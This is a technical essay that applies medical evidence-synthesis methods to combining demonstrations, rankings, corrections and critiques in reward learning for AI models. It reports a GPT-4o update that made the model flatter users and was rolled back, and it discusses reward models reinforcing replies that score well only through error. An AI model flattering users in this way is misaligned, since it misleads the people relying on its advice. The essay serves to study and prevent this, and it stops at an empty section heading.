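# Combining different kinds of human feedback with the methods of medical evidence synthesis

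## Background: learning rewards from people and pooling medical studies

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what people want from their feedback, because writing the goal down as a rule has proved too hard. The feedback comes in several forms, each with its own errors. Medical researchers face a similar difficulty when they combine studies of one treatment that differ in size and quality. Since the late 1980s, statisticians have developed methods for doing this, usually called evidence synthesis. Despite the similarity between the two problems, it is not obvious how much of evidence synthesis transfers to reward learning.

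Suppose a company is training an assistant, a language model that answers people's questions. When a user describes a flawed plan, such as putting all their savings into one company's shares, the assistant can give a frank reply that points out the flaw or an agreeable reply that admires the plan. The company has two sets of feedback on pairs of replies like these (the numbers are invented). It paid experts to examine 25 pairs, with an hour for each pair and access to the facts, and they judged the frank reply better for the user in 18 of them (72%). It also collected 10,000 rankings from users, who spent a few seconds on each and put the frank reply first in 4,500 (45%). The company has to build one set of scores from both, although the experts mostly favored the frank reply and the users more often favored the agreeable one.

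*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, whose training included a new signal made from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Feedback from experts and users conflicted before launch. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, while trials with a small number of users went well. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the user trials, and began rolling it back three days after finishing the release. The update also changed how the model handled memory and added fresher data, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the new signal.

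### Reward functions and four kinds of feedback

A reward function is a rule that scores behaviour by how good it is for the person the system serves. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) writes it as R(s, a), a number for taking action a in situation s. The score for a whole course of behaviour, or trajectory, is the sum of these numbers, usually with later ones counting for less. In the simplest reading for the assistant, s is the user's message and a is the reply.

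Engineers can't observe the true reward function directly, so they estimate it with a reward model, now usually a neural network, that they fit to human feedback. They then score the assistant's replies with this model and adjust the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely. Errors in a reward model are worse than errors in an ordinary survey because training reinforces any reply that scores well, including replies that score well only because the reward model is wrong.

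A demonstration is an example of the desired behaviour, such as a complete reply that an expert writes for the person with the one-company plan. A ranking puts two or more behaviours in order, as when a user sorts three replies from best to worst. The smallest ranking is a pairwise comparison, where the person picks the better of two, and all 10,000 rankings in the company's collection are pairwise comparisons. In a correction, a person changes what the system did. They might rewrite just the sentence in a reply that understates the risk. In robotics, the standard example is someone pushing a robot's arm onto a better path. A critique is a judgement of a single behaviour on its own, such as a thumbs-down on a reply that never mentions the risk.

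These types differ in how much effort they take and how much information they provide. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that comparisons are generally easier to supply than ratings, but each conveys little information. Someone rating a single reply has no reference point and must still keep to a consistent standard. Demonstrations are harder still, since they need a person who can do the task well. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on six types of simulated feedback, and they warn that each type may bring its own biases. We call the unit that carries such a bias a source, meaning one body of feedback of one type, gathered in one way from one group of people, and the company has two of them.

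### Noise and bias

A source can be wrong because of noise or bias. Noise is random error, which averages out as the source provides more data, while bias is systematic error, which more data doesn't remove. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence, explains the difference in its older handbook by imagining that researchers repeat the same study many times. The results would vary around the right answer if the study were only noisy, but would be wrong on average if it were biased.

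Suppose the company wants to know how often users would prefer the frank reply if they had an hour to spare and all the facts, and the true figure is 70% of pairs. Suppose also that each expert judgement favours the frank reply with probability 0.70, so the experts are noisy but unbiased, and that each hurried user favours it with probability 0.45, because agreeable replies are pleasant to read. The users then have a bias of 25 percentage points. For a source of n independent judgements, each favouring the frank reply with probability p, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is √(bias² + p(1 − p)/n).

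| Judgements in the source | Typical error without bias | Typical error with a bias of 25 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 9.2 points | 26.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 25.0 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 25.0 points |

Increasing the number of judgements from 25 to 10,000 removes almost all of the error in the middle column but barely reduces the error in the right column. On these assumptions, four unbiased judgements would give a smaller error than 10,000 biased ones. The large source also looks more trustworthy than it is, because the usual 95% interval around the users' 45% runs only from 44% to 46%, far below 70%.

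Errors this large occur in real surveys. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys' estimates of first-dose COVID-19 vaccination with official counts. By mid-May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, and a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per wave overestimated it by 14. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited with much more care, was off by 4.2 points, and its intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. In April, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses were less informative than 10 responses from a simple random sample.

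Their explanation rests on an exact identity for the error of a sample average:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n the size of the sample, σ the spread of the answers in the population, and ρ the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded it. With about 250 million adults, 250,000 responses and σ near 0.5, the second factor is about 32, so a correlation of roughly 0.01 produces an error of 17 points. Nobody would notice a correlation that small from the survey data alone. Bradley and colleagues could calculate it only because official counts existed, and they reran the analysis allowing for errors of 5% and 10% in those counts. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* describes a similar case in India in the same year, where the survey with a median of 25,000 respondents had an average error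 of 37%, compared with 14% for one with 2,700.

Noise is easier to simulate than bias and gets more attention in experiments on reward learning. Metz and colleagues added random errors centred on zero to their simulated feedback and left real people's biases to be investigated in studies with human subjects.

### Pooling studies by their precision

A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of two or more separate studies. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) divide the work into two stages in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of Cochrane's current handbook. First, the analyst reduces every study to the same kind of estimate, such as the difference in average blood pressure between treated and untreated patients, along with a standard error, which measures how far off the estimate tends to be because of noise. The square of the standard error is the variance.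 Then the analyst takes a weighted average of the estimates.

The commonest choice of weights is inverse-variance weighting, where each study's weight is one over its variance. If study i has estimate Yᵢ and standard error SEᵢ, then

wᵢ = 1/SEᵢ² and pooled estimate = Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ

If the studies are independent and their variances are correct, these weights give the weighted average the smallest possible variance. The biostatistics course text *Meta-analysis* gives the average's standard error as 1/√(Σ wᵢ).

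We can try this by hand with the company's two sources, treating each as a study that estimates the share of pairs in which the frank reply is better. The variance of a share p is p(1 − p)/n.

- Experts: 0.72 × 0.28 / 25 = 0.00806, so the weight is 1/0.00806, or about 124.
- Users: 0.45 × 0.55 / 10,000 = 0.0000248, so the weight is about 40,400.
- Pooled: (124 × 0.72 + 40,400 × 0.45) / 40,524 = 0.451, with a standard error of 1/√40,524, or 0.005.

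The pooled estimate is 45.1%, give or take half a percentage point. The experts receive 0.3% of the weight and move the result by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The arithmetic is correct, but it minimises noise without accounting for bias.

The usual justification for averaging this way is that all the studies estimate the same quantity. Statisticians call this the common-effect model (many still say "fixed-effect"), and under it the studies' results differ only by chance. That is hard to believe for the company's data, because the estimates differ by 27 points, about three times the standard error of the difference.

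A random-effects model relaxes the assumption that all studies share one true value. As Villner and Bottai (2025) describe it in *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis*, each study has its own true value, drawn from a normal distribution around an overall mean, and the study's estimate varies around that true value. The variance of the true values, τ², is one measure of heterogeneity, the differences between studies beyond what noise explains. The weights become 1/(SEᵢ² + τ²). A larger τ² makes the weights more equal because differences in precision then matter less.

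With only two estimates, τ² has a simple formula. The expected square of the difference between them is the sum of their variances plus 2τ², so the natural estimate of τ² is (0.27² − 0.0081)/2, or 0.0324. The experts' weight is now 1/(0.0081 + 0.0324), about 25, and the users' is about 31. The pooled share rises to 57%, with a standard error of 13 points. With the same data, changing one assumption about how the sources differ switched the company's verdict from the agreeable reply to the frank one.

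The random-effects estimate of 57% does not make the correction the company needed. The model treats the studies' true values as exchangeable, meaning that the analyst has no prior reason to expect any particular study's value to lie above or below the mean. The company does have such a reason, because it knows that hurried readers like to hear their plans praised. Deeks and colleagues say that a random-effects average is right only if the studies' biases fall symmetrically on both sides of the truth, which they think is unlikely in practice. Two studies are also too few to estimate τ² well. One standard remedy multiplies the standard error by 12.71 instead of the usual 1.96, which here gives an interval wider than the whole range from 0% to 100%. An analyst who thinks that a particular source leans a particular way has to include that belief explicitly in the calculation, and bias-adjusted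 meta-analysis is designed for this.

### What randomization protects against

Medicine guards against bias mainly through the design of each study, before any results are pooled. In a randomized trial, chance decides which patients receive the treatment. Reeves, Deeks and colleagues (2024), in *Including non-randomized studies on intervention effects*, explain that this tends to balance prognostic factors, the features of patients that affect how they will fare, and so prevents confounding. Confounding occurs when a common cause influences both who gets the treatment and how they do afterwards. If doctors give a new drug mainly to their sickest patients, its users will die more often even if the drug helps them. Random assignment prevents this, and *The Cochrane Collaboration's tool for assessing risk of bias in randomised trials* notes that it works for unknown factors as well as known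 ones.

In an observational study, patients or their doctors choose the treatment, and the researcher records what follows. The researcher can adjust only for differences between the groups that someone has measured well. In *Can statistic adjustment of OR minimize the potential confounding bias for meta-analysis*, Liu, Nie and colleagues (2017) examined adjustment in research on passive smoking and breast cancer among women who do not smoke. They found ten meta-analyses, whose pooled odds ratios (the odds of disease with exposure divided by the odds without it) ran from 1.21 to 1.94. The estimates of individual studies did not converge as researchers adjusted for more factors, although one would hope for convergence if adjustment were removing the confounding. Because the true effect is unknown, Liu and colleagues could not say which estimates were furthest from it.

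Randomized trials have biases too. Patients drop out, and researchers may report outcomes selectively. Villner and Bottai say that trials generally have low internal bias and high external bias. Internal bias is a study's failure to measure what it set out to measure. External bias is the gap between that aim and the question the reader wants answered, and it arises in trials because they tend to enrol a narrower group of patients than doctors go on to treat.

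The company can also randomize which users see which pairs and which reply appears first on the screen. That would stop the most impatient users, for example, from ending up with the hardest pairs. It would not remove a liking for praise that nearly every hurried user shares, because that bias is in the judgements themselves and random assignment only spreads it evenly over the data. If the experts' 25 judgements are more trustworthy, it has to be because of the hour and the facts they had.

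### From studies to feedback

Several of the methods borrowed from medicine are Bayesian. The prior is a probability distribution over the possible answers before seeing the data, and the likelihood is the probability of the observed data under each possible answer. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, gives the posterior, which is the updated distribution over the answers. Inverse-variance weighting is a special case. With normally distributed errors, a common effect and a prior that favours no answer over another, the posterior mean equals the weighted average above.

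Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply the same rule to reward functions. They start from a prior over reward functions and multiply it by the likelihood of each piece of feedback as it arrives. A source of feedback is like a medical study, with noise that depends on its size and a bias that depends on how the company gathered it. Pooling sources carries the same danger as pooling studies, which is that a large source with a small standard error can outweigh a small one that is nearer the truth.

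The first difference from medical meta-analysis arises before any averaging. A medical trial provides an estimate of the quantity the meta-analyst wants, such as a difference in blood pressure. The company wants to know how much better the frank reply is for the user, which is a difference in reward, but experts and users have reported only their choices. The 72% and 45% pooled above measure how often people pick a reply. People can pick the frank reply 72% of the time because the difference in reward is large but they judge it erratically, or because it is small but they judge it reliably. To infer the reward from the choices, the analyst needs a choice model, which is a formula for the probability of each choice given the rewards on offer, and the answer depends on which model the analyst adopts.

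Jeon and colleagues treat every type of feedback as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the set is the two behaviours on the screen. In a demonstration, it is everything the person could have shown, and in a correction, it is every change the person could have made. Nobody observes the last two sets, so the analyst has to assume what they contain, and a wrong assumption can make the inferred reward wrong.

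If people always chose perfectly, each choice would mean that the chosen option has at least as much reward as every other option in the set. How many reward functions this rules out depends on the type of feedback. In a small navigation example from Jeon and colleagues, one demonstration rules out more reward functions than one comparison. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) considers complete collections of feedback rather than single items, and proves that comparisons then leave strictly less ambiguity than either demonstrations or corrections. In these collections, comparisons can relate any two trajectories, while demonstrations and corrections relate only trajectories with the same starting point.

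The number of judgements is therefore a poor measure of how much information a source provides, even before considering bias. A published trial normally includes a standard error or the figures needed to compute one. Rankings and demonstrations don't come with a standard error on the scale of reward, so the analyst has to derive both the estimate and its standard error from an assumption about how people choose.

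## Putting the feedback on one scale and measuring its noise

The usual choice model is what Jeon and colleagues call reward-rational choice. It needs a set of options, called the choice set, C, and a grounding function, ψ, which maps each option to behaviour. The grounding function is needed because a reward function scores behaviour, not clicks or shoves. For example, when someone can switch a robot off, the options are to press the button or leave it alone. ψ maps pressing the button to the robot's path so far followed by standing still, and leaving it alone to the path the robot was about to take.

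The remaining ingredient is the Boltzmann formula, under which people choose better options more often. The probability of choice c under reward function r is

P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. The rationality coefficient, β, sets how reliably people pick the option with the higher reward. At β = 0 they pick at random, and as β grows they almost always pick the best option.

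The formula has two common justifications. Jeon and colleagues derive it by assuming that people come, on average, within a fixed distance of the best available reward, and that their choices are otherwise as random as possible. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) assumes that people feel the true reward of each option plus a random error, and pick whichever option feels better. If the errors follow a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, the result is the Boltzmann formula, with β equal to one over the scale of the errors. Every option's error comes from the same distribution, so the formula includes noise but no bias toward any option.

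### A likelihood for each type of feedback

In a comparison, each reply grounds to itself:

P(A over B) = exp(β r(A)) / [exp(β r(A)) + exp(β r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B)))]

This is the Bradley–Terry model, and it depends only on the gap in reward between the replies.

A ranking of three replies is two choices in a row. The person picks the best of the three, then the better of the remaining two:

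P(A, B, C) = exp(β r(A)) / [exp(β r(A)) + exp(β r(B)) + exp(β r(C))] × exp(β r(B)) / [exp(β r(B)) + exp(β r(C))]

Splitting this ranking into three pairwise comparisons would count two decisions as three. The formula also assumes that people rank from best to worst. Someone who starts by picking the worst reply can produce the same ranking with a slightly different probability.

A demonstration d has a likelihood of the same form, but with far more options:

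P(d) = exp(β r(d)) / Σ exp(β r(x)), summing over all possible behaviours x

This sum can't be computed over every reply an expert might have written, so analysts approximate it, for instance from a sample of alternatives. In robotics, many analysts split the demonstration into steps and multiply the probabilities of the actions. Each action's probability is exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)), where Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in situation s and carrying on from there. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) uses this version because a person can't select a whole trajectory in advance when chance affects what happens along the way.

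Analysts interpret corrections either broadly or narrowly. Under Jeon and colleagues' broad interpretation, a person who pushes a robot's arm has chosen among all possible pushes, and the grounding function bends the rest of the path smoothly to follow the push. For a correction Δ,

P(Δ) = exp(β r(ψ(Δ))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(Δ′))), summing over all possible corrections Δ′

When a user rewrites a sentence that understates the risk, the options are all the possible rewrites, and the grounding function puts the new sentence into the assistant's original reply. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* interprets a correction narrowly, as only a choice of the corrected behaviour over the original, so the likelihood is the same as for a comparison.

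The same edit counts as stronger evidence under the broad interpretation. Suppose the edited reply scores 1 higher than each of 99 other versions (including the original) under one hypothesis, while all 100 are equally good under another. With β = 1, the edit multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 2.7 on the broad interpretation and by 1.5 on the narrow one. The extra evidence is real only if the user was in effect choosing among all 100 versions.

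Critiques are harder, because the person judges one behaviour and the analyst has to supply the alternative. Jeon and colleagues ground a thumbs-up to the reply itself and a thumbs-down to the reply that the person expected:

P(thumbs-up) = exp(β r(reply)) / [exp(β r(reply)) + exp(β r(expected reply))]

They chose this grounding because experiments show that people reward and punish a robot relative to their expectations. But the analyst never sees the expected reply. If users come to expect more of the assistant as it improves, the same reply can get a thumbs-up in spring and a thumbs-down in autumn, even though its reward hasn't changed. For critiques given as ratings, *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the expected reply with a set of cut-off points. For example, a person gives a rating of 3 when the reward they feel falls between the second and third cut-offs. The analyst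 can estimate the cut-offs along with the reward.

An expert might also mark the most harmful sentence in a reply. Jeon and colleagues sketch a likelihood for the opposite task, in which someone picks out the best segment of a trajectory from all segments of the same length. For the worst segment, the sign in the exponent flips:

P(segment g marked) = exp(−β r(g)) / Σ exp(−β r(h)), summing over all segments h of the reply

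Each segment grounds to itself, so the analyst has to assume that a sentence has a reward of its own. This is doubtful for a caveat that makes sense only beside the claim it qualifies. The mark also gives no information about the reply as a whole, because adding the same amount to every segment's reward leaves the probability of the mark unchanged. If the fault is a missing warning, there is no sentence to mark.

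Free text can describe a missing warning, but its grounding has to assume the most. If the user writes "you never mentioned the risk", the choice set is every comment they might have written, and each comment grounds to all the replies consistent with it:

P(comment t) = exp(β r̄(t)) / Σ exp(β r̄(u)), summing over all possible comments u

Here r̄(t) is the average reward of the replies consistent with comment t. The analyst has to decide which other comments were possible and which replies are consistent with each. Jeon and colleagues treat all consistent replies as equally likely, so a reply that mentions the risk and then insults the user counts as much as a good one. The other comments in the choice set help show what the person meant. A robot that never moves obeys the instruction "do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stay still would have said so. *Causally Robust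 Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) relies less on the text because it collects people's reasons alongside their pairwise choices, which still provide an ordinary likelihood.

Feedback can be put into common units without modelling how people choose. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) converts approvals, corrections, rankings, demonstrations and gaze direction into labels of "acceptable" and "unacceptable", with a fixed penalty for each level of harm. It assumes that the feedback is accurate. The method is simple, but when a person has to rank two equally safe actions, the robot labels the lower-ranked one unacceptable. The labels also have no noise term and so no standard error, which a meta-analyst would need to weight them.

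Once every item has a likelihood, an analyst can multiply the likelihoods together, using a separate β for each source. This is correct only if people's errors are independent given the reward, and they aren't independent when ten thousand users all enjoy praise.

### The zero point and scale of a reward

Choices depend only on differences in reward. If an analyst adds 5 to the reward of every reply, the numerator and denominator of the Boltzmann formula grow by the same factor and no probability changes. The added constant can differ from one user's message to the next, because people compare replies to the same message. So the company can't use fitted rewards to tell whether the assistant served one user better than another. The scale is also arbitrary. Doubling every reward and halving β changes no probability, so the data determine only the product of β and the rewards.

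Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what each type of feedback leaves undetermined even with unlimited data. Error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the options, whereas comparisons with Boltzmann errors also reveal the relative sizes of the gaps. If everyone picks the frank reply, it could be slightly or vastly better, but if 73% pick it and β is 1, the gap has to be about 1. Skalse and colleagues warn that this extra information depends very heavily on the errors having exactly the assumed form.

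They also prove that two sources together leave less ambiguity than either alone when each resolves something that the other doesn't. But most sources from the same environment seem to leave similar ambiguities, so pooling them will do more to reduce noise than to determine the scale.

Rewards learned separately can't simply be averaged, because their scales are arbitrary. Suppose the company trains one reward model on the experts' feedback and another on the users'. The expert model gives the frank reply 3 and the agreeable reply 1, while the user model gives them 10 and 15. The frank reply averages 6.5 and the agreeable reply 8, so the agreeable reply ranks higher. Dividing the user model's scores by five and multiplying its β by five doesn't change the choices it predicts, but the averages become 2.5 and 2, so the frank reply ranks higher.

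Baur and colleagues used simulated feedback in four environments to compare averaging with fitting a single reward to all the feedback at once. On a scale where 100 is about the best achievable performance, averaging scored between 47 and 94, and the joint fit scored between 93 and 100.

Meta-analysts face a milder version of this problem when trials measure depression with different questionnaires. They often divide each trial's difference in means by the standard deviation of its patients' scores, which puts all the trials in a common unit. The logarithm of the odds of a choice is already a standardized difference, and its unit is the noise in people's choices. The two measures share a weakness, because the size of the unit depends on the group. A trial whose patients are unusually alike will have a larger standardized effect for the same benefit. Likewise, a more consistent group of annotators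 will produce a larger gap between fitted rewards for the same true gap.

### How β sets the strength of the evidence

Suppose the frank reply's reward is either 1 higher or 1 lower than the agreeable reply's, and a person picks the frank reply. The probability of that choice is 1/(1 + e^−β) if the frank reply is better and 1/(1 + e^β) if it is worse. The ratio of the first probability to the second is e^β, so this single comparison multiplies the odds that the frank reply is better by e^β.

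| β | Chance of picking a reply that is better by 1 | Shift in the odds from one comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 20 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 |

An analyst who assumes β is 10 when the person's true β is 1 will be badly overconfident. In about one in eight sets of five independent judgements, most of the judgements will be wrong, and the analyst will then favour the wrong hypothesis at odds of at least 22,000 to 1. With the correct β, three wrong judgements and two right ones would give odds of only 2.7 to 1.

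β also provides the standard error that rankings lack. Assume for simplicity that all pairs in the company's collection have the same reward gap. If a share p of n judgements favours the frank reply, then

gap = ln(p/(1 − p)) / β and standard error = 1 / (β√(np(1 − p)))

With β = 1 for both sources, the experts' 72% becomes a gap of 0.94 with a standard error of 0.45, and the users' 45% becomes a gap of −0.20 with a standard error of 0.02. Each source's inverse-variance weight is β²np(1 − p), so doubling its β quadruples its weight and halves its estimated gap.

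Lowering β for a source that the company distrusts has the unwelcome effect of pushing the source's estimate away from zero. At β = 0.1, the users' weight falls by a factor of 100, but their estimate moves from −0.20 to −2.0, because a 45% share implies a large gap if people answer almost at random. Power priors reduce a source's weight without moving its estimate.

How much a wrong β matters depends on what other data the analyst has. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that it matters little when all the demonstrations come from a single source, the rest of the model is right and the data are unlimited. Under those conditions, using the wrong positive β only rescales the reward function, which still ranks policies (rules for choosing actions) in the correct order.

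This reassurance doesn't apply when two sources differ in reliability. Suppose the experts compared replies that differ only in accuracy, the users compared replies that differ only in warmth, and the true β is 2 for the experts and 1 for the users. A new reply gains 1 in reward for accuracy and loses 1.5 for warmth, so it is worse overall by 0.5. An analyst who assumes β = 1 for both will infer a gain of 2 and a loss of 1.5, and conclude that the reply is better by 0.5. More data won't correct this, because the analyst has assumed the wrong ratio between the two βs.

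### Fitting β for each type of feedback

Many researchers leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or use one constant for every type of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues first tested fitting β separately for each type. They gave a person a reward function and asked for feedback as if it were the person's own goal. Since the reward was known, β was the only unknown in the Boltzmann formula, and they chose the value that made the observed feedback most probable. They then used this β to infer rewards that the learner did not know.

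The simulations used small grids of coloured squares, where the reward for a path depended on the colours along it. The feedback was demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops. Calibration used five pieces of feedback for each of four known reward functions, and the learner then inferred a new reward from five more pieces. When the simulated people made many errors, the fitted β led to much better decisions than β = 1 and did about as well as the true β.

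Overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it. Ghosal and colleagues explain this with short proofs. If a person always chooses perfectly, the true reward function is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the analyst assumes, even if it is too low. But if the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They therefore advise guessing low when a good estimate isn't available.

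Later experiments mostly support this, though the result depends on the amount of data. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested four values of β against four kinds of simulated demonstrator, from random to optimal. With few demonstrations, the method did best with a β lower than the true one. With more data, the true value explained the behaviour better.

Baur and colleagues tested what happens when the simulated people are noisier than the model assumes. With all four feedback types in use, the learner kept at least 90% of its performance on two grids when only the comparisons were noisier than assumed, but 38% on one grid and 50% on the other when the demonstrations were. The other feedback types can apparently compensate for underestimated noise in some sources but not in all of them.

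β also affects which type of feedback is worth collecting. Jeon and colleagues had found that demonstrations were the most informative at first, with comparisons becoming more useful later for fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues gave all types the same β and found that the order depended on its value. Demonstrations were more informative when people were reliable, but comparisons overtook them when people erred often. Someone giving a demonstration has many options, most of which may reveal little about the reward, and a noisy person will often land on one of those. A comparison has two options, and the learner can choose both to be informative.

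The advice to guess low has a drawback here. In one simulation, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons, so the default of 1 was wrong for both. The learner then asked for too few comparisons because it treated them as noisier than they were. Correcting β when choosing what to ask produced a large part of the improvement.

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Myopic people gave too little weight to later rewards, and optimistic people overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Fitting β reduced the harm from myopia compared with using the default value, but made no real difference for optimism. The fitted value for a myopic person stayed nearly the same across reward functions, so a value fitted during calibration remained useful for a new task. For an optimistic person it varied widely, and at extreme levels of optimism the Boltzmann formula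 did not fit the behaviour well under any reward function.

With extreme myopia, however, the learner did worse than one that knew the true bias, even though β was stable and the formula fitted closely. Many different reward functions explained the short-sighted behaviour about equally well.

The study's only human participants were seven volunteers. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, and the researchers calibrated β on four of the functions before testing it on the fifth. They deliberately made the demonstrations difficult by using controls that slipped. The fitted β did better than the default for demonstrations and no worse for comparisons, which the volunteers answered almost perfectly. The benefit was largest when the learner could choose which type of feedback to request. This is encouraging, but a test with seven people using awkward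 controls on a grid can't establish how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

It is also unclear how the company would calibrate its users. It could ask them to pick the reply with fewer factual errors and check their answers. That would measure how reliably they apply a criterion the company gave them, but the company needs to know how reliably they recognize what is good for them. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of calibration may be difficult in many settings, and leave methods that don't need a known reward to future work.

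### Estimating reliability from ordinary feedback

Some researchers had already begun to treat β as variable. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, let it depend on both the teacher and the question, so that a teacher can be reliable on one topic and not on another. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, simulated 21 teachers with β between 0 and 4 and found that always asking the most reliable one was not the best policy. This fits the result on noiseless comparisons, since a teacher who never errs shows which of two options is better but not by how much. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) added a procedure for estimating β, which earlier work had assumed was known.

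The main change since 2025 is that researchers can now estimate reliability together with the reward, and attach a standard error to the result. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, model reliability as a function of the annotator's context, such as age or other demographic factors. They alternate between improving the reward and reliability estimates. The choice formula multiplies reliability by reward, so they have to fix part of the reliability function in advance, or the data could not separate the two. The fixed part works like a unit of measurement, and an analyst has to choose it on grounds other than the data.

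They also derive confidence intervals for the difference in reward between two replies, which is close to what a meta-analyst would want from each source. The intervals account for noise, including noise in the reliability estimates, but not for the possibility that the choice model is wrong.

Another approach uses disagreement among annotators. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a procedure that alternates between inferring the true preference on each pair and scoring each annotator's reliability. It needs no known reward, but it is risky when most annotators share a bias, because their agreement suggests low noise without ruling out the bias. If the company pooled its experts and users on the same pairs, the experts would often disagree with the majority, and such a procedure could rate them as unreliable.

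Response times add information that the choices lack. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) models choices and times together, using a model from psychology in which people accumulate evidence until they are ready to decide. Larger gaps in reward lead to faster answers, and if the analyst ignores the times, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. *ResponseRank* (2025) also uses times as a signal of how strong a preference is. The signal would be hard to interpret for the company's users, since a click after two seconds could mean that the choice was obvious or that the user hadn't read a reply.

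*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that a common model gives each annotator one β for all contexts, and describes newer models that let β vary. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) gives each question a separate β for every feature of the options, where zero means that the person paid no attention to that feature. An analyst could use this model to represent users who noticed a reply's tone but missed its advice about risk. But the robot sets these values before it asks the question, so they are assumed rather than measured.

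Practice has changed less than the methods. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* still sets the noise scale to 1 for simplicity. Metz and colleagues applied one noise scheme to all their feedback types. A year later, Baur and colleagues again used simulated feedback in their tests.

### Where a fitted β falls short

All these methods estimate how often people's choices depart from the reward, but the departures may not be random. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that perfectly Boltzmann-rational people would need to know exactly how good each option is, and a user who has spent four seconds on a reply about investments doesn't know that.

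Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and compared a learner that knew the bias with one that assumed Boltzmann noise with β = 10. The wrong assumption reduced the learner's accuracy far more than switching from one bias to another did. In one of their grids, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward without seeing a better one further away. A learner that assumes Boltzmann noise infers that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one, or better.

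*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* gives a theoretical reason for the contrast. In its analysis, a wrong β is harmless with unlimited data, but even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor, which sets how much people care about later rewards, can lead to a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. This is a worst-case result, so it is consistent with the partial success with myopia in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, but it means that more demonstrations won't necessarily fix the problem.

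Learning the bias from the same data is difficult. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe impossibility theorems by Armstrong and Mindermann for learners that infer both the reward and the person's way of choosing from one stream of behaviour. A learner that prefers the simplest joint explanation always has degenerate solutions available, which fit the behaviour but get the reward wrong.

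β can help against bias when someone has outside information about which judgements are biased. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, had a language model estimate the probability that each choice reflected a known cognitive bias, such as giving too much weight to the first number one sees. They then lowered β for the suspect choices. In their main test, they simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained with these adjusted values gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before any training.

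With a single β for all the labels, the figure was about 2% at each of the four values tested. The arithmetic would suggest this, since a shared β rescales the rewards but leaves the majority's answer on top. The improvement came from the judge's ability to spot the bias. Correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, and by at most one point for the four types where it was close to guessing.

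The company's users present a simple case of the same difficulty. If the frank reply really is better, people with any positive β should pick it more than half the time, but the users picked it 45% of the time. If the company fitted β on pairs where it knew the right answer, and ruled out negative values, the best fit would be zero and the company would have to discard all 10,000 rankings. Liu, Lu and Sun's model allows negative values, and one would fit the 45%. But the company would then be treating the rejected reply as the better one in every pair, including pairs of equally flattering replies, where the users may judge quite well. To keep what is useful in the rankings, the company has to work out what is biasing them, in which direction, and by how much.

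## Listing the biases of each source

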